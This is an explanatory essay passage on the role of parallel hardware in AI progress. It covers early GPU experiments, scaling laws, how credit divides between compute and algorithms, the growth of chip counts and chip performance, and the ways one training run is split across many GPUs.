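The best-known large experiment of the period used no GPUs. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, suspected that networks had failed to learn complex concepts partly because long training times had led researchers to shrink their networks and datasets. At Google, they trained a network with a billion weights on 10 million unlabeled stills from YouTube videos, which took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. One unit in the network learned to respond to faces and could tell them from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "not a face". After further training with labels, the network sorted photographs into 22,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best.

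Google's experiment depended on parallelism as much as any GPU experiment did. A single copy of the network occupied 169 machines, and several copies trained simultaneously on different parts of the data. GPUs made such experiments cheaper. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues trained a similar network with 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days on three servers, each with four gaming cards. Its best unit recognised faces with 88% accuracy. This isn't clearly better than Google's 81.7%, because the networks and test images differed somewhat. Coates and colleagues also didn't repeat the test with 22,000 categories, but they reproduced the main finding with 12 GPUs instead of 16,000 CPU cores. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) presented the system as a way for companies and institutions with little money to do this kind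 of research.

Cheap parallel arithmetic then allowed Coates and colleagues to train a network with 11.2 billion weights, the largest in the published literature at the time, in about three days on 16 servers. It did worse than their smaller network in their own tests, with accuracy falling from 88.2% to 86.5% on faces, from 80.2% to 74.5% on upper bodies and from 73.0% to 69.4% on cats. They concluded that they hadn't yet found a combination of algorithm and network design that could use the extra size.

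AlexNet produced the result that convinced most of the field, and it used much less hardware. Designed by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, it won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Training on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design from the 1980s that applies the same small filters all over an image. Its designers expected their results to improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

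AlexNet is weaker evidence than the handwriting experiment that GPUs made the difference, though it is often treated as proof. Krizhevsky and his colleagues also used recent techniques that made large networks easier to train, and labelled photographs that hadn't existed a few years earlier. They probably couldn't have succeeded without GPUs, since at the speed ratios above a single run would have taken months on a CPU, but GPUs probably wouldn't have been enough without the photographs.

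### How error falls with compute

A few famous successes can't show how much capability a given amount of computing buys. Scaling laws are more systematic. To find one, researchers train many networks of the same design with increasing amounts of training compute (the total FLOP used to train a model) and record the error of each. For language models, the error is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The results usually lie close to a curve of the form

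L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that fit the measurements. E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so some error would remain however much compute one used.

For small transformers, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured an α of 0.093. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss (the part above E), and halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study of the Chinchilla model used different data and found an α of 0.154, which would lower the compute needed for halving to about 90 times. Returns diminish steeply at either value, but they have been regular enough that a company could estimate in advance roughly what a larger run would gain.

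The formula contains only the total FLOP, so parallel hardware changes how long training takes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as typical of notable models in 2023. One arithmetic unit doing 3 billion operations a second would need about 137,000 years to do that many. If it ran for only one year, the two values of α imply that the model's reducible loss would be three to six times as high. A modern CPU core can do dozens of operations per cycle, but it would still need thousands of years. This is the most direct argument that parallelism made modern networks possible, and it doesn't depend on any particular historical episode.

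Loss isn't the same as capability, however. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connected compute to something closer to what users notice. They took 1,324 scores achieved by 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge), and gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. The expected score is

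score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is now the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the method can compare models that never took the same test. GPT-4, from March 2023, comes out at 1.60, and GPT-5 in its "high" setting at 2.65.

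Ho and colleagues then looked at families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Within each family, capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and ten times the compute raised it by about 0.39 on average. The best available models were improving by 0.55 a year. More compute clearly raises capability, but frontier models differ in method as well as in compute.

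### Dividing the credit

Other fields relied on growing computing power before language models did. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examines chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, where computing power had grown by between 38% and 145% a year since 1990. The study attributes at least half of the improvement in these fields to that growth. This share includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power, so the effect of the hardware alone is smaller.

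For language models, researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the FLOP, it counts as a tenfold gain. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this measure to hundreds of published language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that they found algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute used had grown by a factor of about 10 million. On a logarithmic scale, that attributes about 60% of the progress to compute and 40% to algorithms. Whitfill has argued that the estimated gain from algorithms may be about ten times too high, because the more efficient models also tended to be the larger ones.

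Ho and colleagues' 2025 study tried to avoid this problem. Their equation is

C = k·ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability that each increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from the Meta families, since the models in a family share the same methods, and then used it to work out b for every other model. At the frontier, b rose by about 0.3 a year, which is a little over half of the total rise of 0.55. Put another way, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year.

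Their range for the sixfold figure is 1 to 50. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, which they could estimate from only three families of four models each. The first two families give annual gains of 5 and 4 times, but the third gives 20 times, and they couldn't explain why. Better methods could have added anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units of capability a year, or between a fifth and nine-tenths of the total. This range is too wide to show whether compute or algorithms contributed more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also reports that some estimates could change by nearly a factor of ten under different assumptions.

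Published estimates with similar figures also don't always support each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three estimates, in which the required compute halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. It points out that the first two are for training a model and the third is for running one, so the third doesn't confirm the first two.

### Gains that only appear at scale

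*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead tried to trace the factor of 22,000 to individual improvements. Its researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so all the tested changes since the LSTM, including the transformer itself, together cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 given by multiplying their separate savings. Adding rough estimates from other studies for better data and a few further techniques brought the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

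The study attributes most of the gap to scale. Suppose that an old method's reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−a) and a new method's falls as C^(−b), with b larger than a. The new method matches the old one with a fraction of its compute, and the saving grows as C^(1−a/b). If a is two-thirds of b, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving ten times larger. The LSTM and the transformer seem to differ in this way, since the transformer's advantage grew with scale in the experiments. Extending the curves to the compute of 2023 gives these savings.

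| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row refers to a change in how developers divide a given amount of compute between network size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into larger networks. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the network and its training data should grow in equal proportion. This change also matters more for large training runs than for small ones.

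At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by the study's estimate, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. This would mean that most of the progress in algorithms was available only to those with a lot of compute. But the estimate is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million weights, and an LSTM tuned as much as transformers have been might do better at scale. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the estimated gain if the gap between the exponents is off by 25% in either direction, though the exact multipliers are less certain.

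Data complicates the division further. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues the claim in its title and describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the changes in network design from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2, a recent open model, with the changes in data over a similar period. GPT-2 learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, open datasets drew on the whole web and filtered it much more carefully. The essay finds that data accounts for most of the gain, but calls it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is more sceptical about data's contribution, citing a large comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three.

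Improving data also takes compute. Developers can filter a dataset by training a classifier to predict which documents will improve a model, and they then have to train models to find out whether the filter worked.

### A better model from less training

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are probably the best evidence against giving compute most of the credit. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a very large run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, many people found it disappointing, and it seemed to confirm reports that scaling had stopped working. GPT-5 followed in August and was much better. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, but GPT-5 probably used less. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI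 built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model as 2024's GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvements entirely from later stages of training.

Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5 a capability score of 2.09 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65. With no change in method, closing that gap would have taken about 28 times as much training compute, or between 16 and 110 times as much depending on which Meta model family is used for k. A trend based only on training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

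Parallel hardware still mattered. SemiAnalysis attributes the gains mainly to more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The attempts are independent, so they can run in parallel. GPT-5's score also comes from a setting in which it writes a long chain of thought before answering, which uses more computing per question. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, at a much higher cost per answer. GPT-5 therefore suggests that the size of a training run is a poor basis for judging a model, but it doesn't show that developers could have managed with much less computing overall.

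Scaling did not fail in GPT-4.5 either, at least by this measure. GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 more than GPT-4, although some of that gain must come from two years of better methods. But expectations had risen by then, because OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, had already scored 2.16 five months earlier.

Another objection is that many important ideas came from small experiments. Cireşan and colleagues used one graphics card, AlexNet needed two, and the original transformer needed eight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that the papers that first explored many of the improvements it studies ran experiments only slightly larger than its own. None of these ideas needed a data centre, and more hardware would have been of little use without them, as Coates and colleagues found with their 11-billion-weight network.

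But recognising an idea's importance can take more compute than having the idea. A small experiment will undervalue a method whose advantage grows with scale, and some methods that look worse in small tests might turn out better in large ones. Kaplan and colleagues gave mistaken advice about network size, which later researchers traced partly to the small size of the test models, and it took larger experiments to correct it.

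### Why the credit is hard to divide

Economists have a similar problem when they explain growth. They measure labour and capital, then attribute whatever growth is left over to technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how researchers do the same with AI. The usual model is

capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, which researchers infer from whatever compute doesn't explain. If both double, capability quadruples, and each gets half the credit on a logarithmic scale.

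The same work argues that this model is wrong, because progress in algorithms has mostly favoured large runs. In the extreme case it considers, better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to use them. The simplest formula with this property sets capability to the smaller of A and T. If both rise from 1 to 100, so does capability, but raising either one alone would have no effect, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them. The right model is probably somewhere between the two, and the percentages in the studies above depend on assuming the first.

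Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever-larger transformers that all have the same improvement, which is to use only some of the network's weights for each token. Compared with LSTMs given the same compute, their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero. The developers in this example only buy more compute and invent nothing new, but the gain looks like algorithmic progress when LSTMs are the baseline.

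Finally, developing algorithms also takes chips. Raina and colleagues used a graphics card to cut the training of a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. A laboratory with that card could test twenty or more ideas in the time it once needed for one. If the twentieth idea worked, a study of the kind above would count the whole gain as algorithmic, although the laboratory might never have got that far on a CPU. Algorithms also affect hardware, because a method that uses chips well gives companies a reason to buy more of them.

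The published estimates are therefore useful for working out how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one, but they are a poor guide to how much progress there would have been without parallel hardware. A single arithmetic unit running at 3 gigahertz completes about 10¹⁷ FLOP in a year. At a scale not far below that, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the benefit of a decade's new algorithms at about 20-fold instead of 3,360-fold. Someone limited to that unit would have lost most of the compute and, if the extrapolation is right, most of the benefit of the algorithms too. Researchers might have found other methods that suited serial machines better, but few have had a reason to look for them.

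## Did the growth in computing come from faster clocks, wider chips, more chips or longer runs?

Five numbers determine how much arithmetic a training run does:

training compute = chips × operations per cycle × clock rate × utilisation × time

A chip's peak FLOP/s is its operations per cycle multiplied by its clock rate, and utilisation is the share of that peak that a program uses. Of the five factors (clock rate, operations per cycle, utilisation, number of chips and run length), only a higher clock rate makes a chip faster in the serial sense. More chips and more operations per cycle add parallel throughput, and a longer run gives the same machine more time.

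In its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, OpenAI estimated the computation used to train AlexNet in two ways. The first used hardware and training time. AlexNet trained for about five and a half days on two graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, which comes to 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 33%. The second counted the operations directly, from the size of the network and its 90 passes through the training images, and the result was within 10% of the first. For most models, OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of 2 or 3, which is enough to compare totals that differ by factors of thousands.

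### From 2 chips to 800

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold each year. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Between 1959 and 2012, training compute doubled only about every two years, close to the pace of Moore's law.

The analysis divides the history into four eras. Before 2012, few researchers used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most large results used one to eight GPUs, each rated at 1 to 2 trillion FLOP/s. From 2014 to 2016, researchers used 10 to 100 GPUs, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion FLOP/s. In 2016 and 2017, they found ways to use many more chips, including much larger batches of training data, faster connections between chips, and architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of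 network designs.

OpenAI concluded that the growth happened mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Its figures for AlexNet and for an architecture search that Google ran in 2016 let readers check this.

| | AlexNet | Architecture search | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 800 | 400 times |
| Peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7 times |
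| Days of training | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1 times |
| Assumed utilisation | 33% | 33% | none |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 5,400 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the larger number of chips accounts for 70% of the increase, the longer run for 19% and the better chips for 11%. But the search was unusually easy to divide, because its 800 GPUs trained 12,800 separate small networks. They needed to exchange results much less than if they had trained one large network.

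### Why tenfold a year didn't last

Later data gave a lower rate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the largest public database of AI models, found in 2024 that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. For frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest when released, growth averaged 5.3 times a year over the whole period but slowed to 4.2 times a year after 2018. Epoch recommends summarising recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year.

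One can test these rates by extrapolating from GPT-3, which came out in May 2020 and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year would put the largest model of March 2023 at between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling every 3.4 months would have given nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 14 times Epoch's estimate.

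Part of the difference comes from AlphaGo Zero, the last point in OpenAI's original series. Most of its training compute went into simulating games to produce data, so Epoch excludes it and a related program, AlphaGo Master, from the frontier trend. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, at 3.3 times a year.

The slowdown appears even without them, and Epoch isn't sure why. It suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computing already available, so researchers could expand quickly until they needed large clusters built for the purpose. The chip counts fit this explanation. They rose from AlexNet's 2 GPUs to the architecture search's 800 in four years, growing about 4.5 times a year. In *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Rahman compares that search with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,384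 GPUs in 2024. That is a 20-fold increase over eight years, or only about 1.5 times a year. Google used even more chips for its Gemini Ultra model but didn't publish the details, so the later rate may be somewhat low.

Growth hasn't slowed further since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

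### Chips, time and performance since 2018

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018 by fitting separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the run and the peak performance of each chip, using the ten largest models at each point in time. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
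| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

At these rates, the number of chips would grow 23-fold in six years, the length of a run 13-fold and the performance of a chip 8-fold. The number of chips is therefore probably the largest factor, but the ranges for chips and run length overlap.

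The three growth rates multiply to 3.65 times a year, whereas Epoch's direct measurement of training compute gives 4.17. The gap comes from missing data. Developers often publish only some of these numbers, and Epoch fitted each trend to every model for which it had that number, so each row describes a slightly different set of models. When Epoch took only the models with all three numbers, multiplied the numbers for each model and fitted a trend to the results, it got 4.27, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17.

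There is only weak evidence that rising utilisation is the missing factor. Epoch estimated that it grew about 1.1 times a year, and 3.65 × 1.1 is about 4.0, but the estimate comes from only 22 models and its range includes the possibility of no growth. The 4.27 figure doesn't use this estimate. Utilisation also can't grow for long, because it can't exceed 100%, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts it at between 20% and 70% in machine-learning training.

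Unlike the other two factors, a longer run allows more steps in sequence, so a run that lasts 13 times as long can complete 13 times as many at the same speed. Developers therefore gained serial computation after clock speeds had stalled, by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, so run length can't keep growing at the same rate.

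*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so they contributed equally.

The largest machines at the start and end of that period show the same even split. Summit, a US government supercomputer, had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips in 2019. Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI, had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips in March 2025 and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Colossus had about 7 times as many chips, each nearly 8 times as fast.

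Growth of 2.5 times a year in machines' performance is compatible with growth of more than 4 times a year in the computing used for training runs. Companies' machines grew faster than governments', at 3.0 times a year when Pilz and colleagues count each chip's fastest number format. Training runs also became about 1.4 times longer each year, and together these rates would increase the computing per run 4.2 times a year. The largest known runs could also fit on part of a machine, since the largest company systems had about ten times the performance those runs required throughout the period.

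Epoch's analysis estimates that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 per year, while Pilz and colleagues estimate 1.6. I wouldn't give this difference much weight, because Epoch's figure also becomes 1.6 if the trend starts in 2017 instead of 2018.

### What changed inside the chip

Performance per chip could have grown through faster clocks or through more operations per cycle, and published specifications show which it was. The GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet, had 512 small cores. Each could do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, at a clock rate of 1.54 gigahertz:

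512 × 2 × 1.54 billion = 1.58 trillion FLOP/s

Nvidia's H100, which became widespread in 2023, has a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly 630 times as much. Its clock rate is less than 1.3 times as high, so it must do at least 480 times as many operations per cycle.

This comparison favors the newer chip, because the GTX 580's figure is for 32-bit numbers and the H100's is for 16-bit numbers. According to Epoch's hardware report, the H100 is about 15 times faster in 16-bit arithmetic than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At 32 bits it would reach about 66 trillion FLOP/s, 42 times the GTX 580's peak. The 630-fold gain then breaks down into a factor of less than 1.3 from the clock, at least 32 from doing more 32-bit operations per cycle, and about 15 from the switch to 16-bit numbers and the circuits built for them.

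Those circuits are called tensor cores. An ordinary core multiplies individual numbers, while a tensor core multiplies two small matrices with a single instruction. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors that come with shorter numbers, although to protect accuracy, developers often train a model with longer formats than they use to run it.

Faster clocks seem to explain even less of the growth in compute for whole training runs. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 40 million times as much training compute as AlexNet. Even if GPT-4's chips had run at the H100's clock rate, faster clocks would account for less than 2% of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

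### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a more detailed breakdown in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023). He compared the company's chips by their peak speed at inference, which means running a trained model. The K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations a second and the H100 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times as many. He divided the gain as follows.

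| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | about 16 |
| Complex instructions | about 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | about 2.5 |
| Sparsity | about 2 |
| Total | about 1,000 |

The largest gain came from replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. A multiplier circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length, and cutting the length to a quarter can give 16 times the speed. Dally's figures for energy have a similar ratio, with 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to multiply two 32-bit integers and 0.2 for two 8-bit integers.

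Complex instructions reduce the share of a chip's energy that goes to work other than arithmetic. Fetching and decoding an instruction, and fetching the numbers it needs, takes about 30 picojoules. A single 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so an instruction that performs one spends 95% of its energy on overhead. A tensor-core instruction has the same overhead but uses about 110 picojoules for arithmetic, so overhead is only about a fifth of its energy.

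The manufacturing process shrank from 28 nanometres to 5, but Dally credits this with a factor of only 2.5. The Next Platform, a trade publication that reported on his talk, includes higher clock rates in that 2.5. It gives number formats a factor of just 4, probably because the numbers are a quarter as long, and attributes the rest to chip architecture. Dally's slides give number formats a factor of 16, as does *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's own account of the talk.

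Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips can do this when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations in its peak figures as if the chip had done them. A network without those zeros gets no benefit. Without sparsity, and in the 16-bit format more common in training, the H100 is about 250 times as fast as the K20X.

Dally notes that parallelism improves a chip's performance but not its efficiency. Without the energy savings from shorter numbers and lower overhead, a chip with hundreds of times as many active arithmetic units would have needed hundreds of times as much power and reached the same limit that stopped clock rates from rising.

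Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, now accounts for most new spending on AI chips. A later version of Dally's chart, in slides that the National Academies published, extends the gain to 5,000-fold in 12 years, which implies a peak of about 20,000 trillion operations a second. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally attributed most of the gain to number formats as short as 4 bits, complex instructions, sparsity and joining several pieces of silicon in one package. Doubling the silicon and halving the length of the numbers would together make a chip about four times as fast as an H100 at the same clock rate.

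According to the later chart, efficiency improved 1,250-fold. The remaining factor of 4 probably comes from larger chips that use more power, and buyers pay for both the extra size and the extra power.

### What engineering bought and what money bought

Higher spending bought more chips and, together with better engineering, raised the performance of each chip. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, after inflation, while the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6. The cost per chip, including its share of the servers and network, therefore rose by about 19% a year.

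Performance grew 2.5 times a year and cost grew 1.9 times, so performance per dollar improved about 1.3 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in these machines' performance, and better performance per dollar accounts for about 30%. The cost estimates are rough, since Pilz and colleagues expect one in ten to be wrong by more than a factor of 3.

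In the figures for training runs, spending also accounts for the larger share of compute growth. Epoch's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold annual growth in training compute, and spending's share is nearly 80%. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, from September 2025, reports slower annual growth, by a factor of 2.4 for cost and 4.4 for compute, which would make spending's share about 60%.

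Spending on computing has grown more steadily than performance per dollar, which, according to Epoch AI, was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as companies switched to Blackwell chips. Budgets rose throughout. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. More efficient hardware therefore added only about a third each year to the growth that extra capacity alone would have provided.

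Epoch AI measures the capacity of data centres in H100 equivalents, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. The record capacity for a single site rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, doubling roughly every seven months.

This accounting still understates engineering's contribution, because it credits some of that contribution to the number of chips. Chips working on the same neural network have to exchange results constantly. In 2011, the standard connection on machine-learning hardware carried 32 gigabytes a second, while an H100's dedicated links carry 900. Without faster links and software to coordinate the work, many of the chips companies bought could have sat idle until data arrived.

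Training methods also limit how many chips a run can use effectively. OpenAI's history of 2014 to 2016 describes diminishing returns from splitting the training examples among more chips, which limited the value of larger runs. A laboratory with more money could have bought more GPUs, but it would have had trouble using them to train a single network.

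## How far can one training run be spread across more chips?

Developers can divide the training of one network among thousands of chips in four ways, which differ in what the chips have to exchange. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a run that combined three of them to train Falcon-180B, a transformer with 180 billion weights in 80 layers, on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

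### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds an identical copy of the network and processes different examples. Falcon-180B's developers used 64 copies. Each gradient step covered 2,048 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so each copy processed 32 passages. The copies work independently until the end of the step, when they average their gradients (the results of the backward pass, one number for each weight) so that their weights stay identical. Even with the most efficient method, each copy receives about two numbers per weight, or about 360 billion numbers, at every step.

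In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers. Each copy of Falcon-180B had eight stages of ten layers, and each stage passed its results to the next. This needs little communication, but the stages have to work in order. If a copy sent all its passages through together, only one stage would be busy at a time, and the GPUs would be idle for seven-eighths of the run. Developers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches, and send them through one after another. With P stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

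(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, each GPU is idle for 7/39 of the time, or about 18%. Newer schedules can eliminate the idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for, but they need about twice as much memory. Pipelining keeps more GPUs busy but doesn't shorten the chain of operations, because every token still has to go through all 80 layers in order.

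Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across several GPUs. When GPUs each compute part of a sum, they have to combine their results before the next calculation can start. They therefore exchange data after every one or two matrix multiplications, which is practical only over very fast connections. Falcon-180B's training run split each stage across the eight GPUs of one server.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts networks. Each layer in these networks contains many sets of weights, called experts, and a small routing calculation sends each token to only one or a few of them. Different GPUs hold different experts, so tokens travel between GPUs at every layer. Falcon-180B didn't use experts, so its GPU count is 64 copies × 8 stages × 8 GPUs per stage, or 4,096.

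*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) argues that these four methods are the only ones available. Developers can split a single matrix multiplication only by its examples or by its weights. Otherwise, they have to give different GPUs different multiplications, either from successive layers or from different experts in the same layer.

Large runs combine data, pipeline and tensor parallelism because the traffic from each method grows as developers use it more, while the number of GPUs is the number of copies of the network times the number of stages per copy times the number of GPUs sharing each matrix. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how to minimise traffic in a large cluster when the network and the batch stay the same size. If the cluster grows 10,000-fold, it should have 10 times as many copies, 10 times as many stages and 100 times as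 many GPUs sharing each matrix. Tensor parallelism grows most because developers can cut a matrix by both rows and columns, so its traffic rises only with the square root of the number of pieces.

A training run still has to compute layers and take gradient steps in order, however many chips it uses. The network's design sets the number of layers, while the number of gradient steps depends on how much data each step can usefully process.

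### How large a batch is useful

A gradient computed from one batch is only an estimate of the gradient for all the data. When batches are small, the estimate is mostly noise, so combining two batches into one step achieves about as much as taking two steps. When batches are very large, the estimate is already accurate, and doubling the batch hardly improves it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the transition:

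(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples processed in doing so. S_min is the fewest steps possible, which would take very large batches, and E_min is the fewest examples possible, which would take very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. Because E equals the batch size times S, the formula can be solved for S and E at any batch size.

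| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 9 | 1.125 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.125 | 9 |

Beyond the critical batch size, a developer can still save some time by using more chips, but each further saving requires much more arithmetic. Doubling the batch from an eighth to a quarter of the critical size cuts the number of steps by 44% and increases the arithmetic by 11%, whereas doubling it from four to eight times the critical size cuts the steps by only 10% and increases the arithmetic by 80%.

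McCandlish and his colleagues proposed estimating the critical batch size from the gradient noise scale, which measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary relative to the size of their average. In tests on eight tasks, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet to millions of game observations for agents playing Dota 2. The noise scale also rose during training. Larger batches become useful as a network improves because its remaining errors can be detected only in a large sample.

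Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) later measured the critical batch size for language models directly. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, they trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and defined the critical size as the largest batch size at which training takes at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling would. With the amount of data fixed, a network ten times as large had a critical batch size only about 22% larger. When the data grew tenfold along with the network, the critical size roughly tripled, so most of the increase came from the data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the number of steps needed at a given batch size depends mainly on the amount of data.

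If the pattern continues, training on ten times as much data would allow batches three times as large and take about 3.4 times as many steps. The serial part of training would therefore keep growing, but more slowly than the data.

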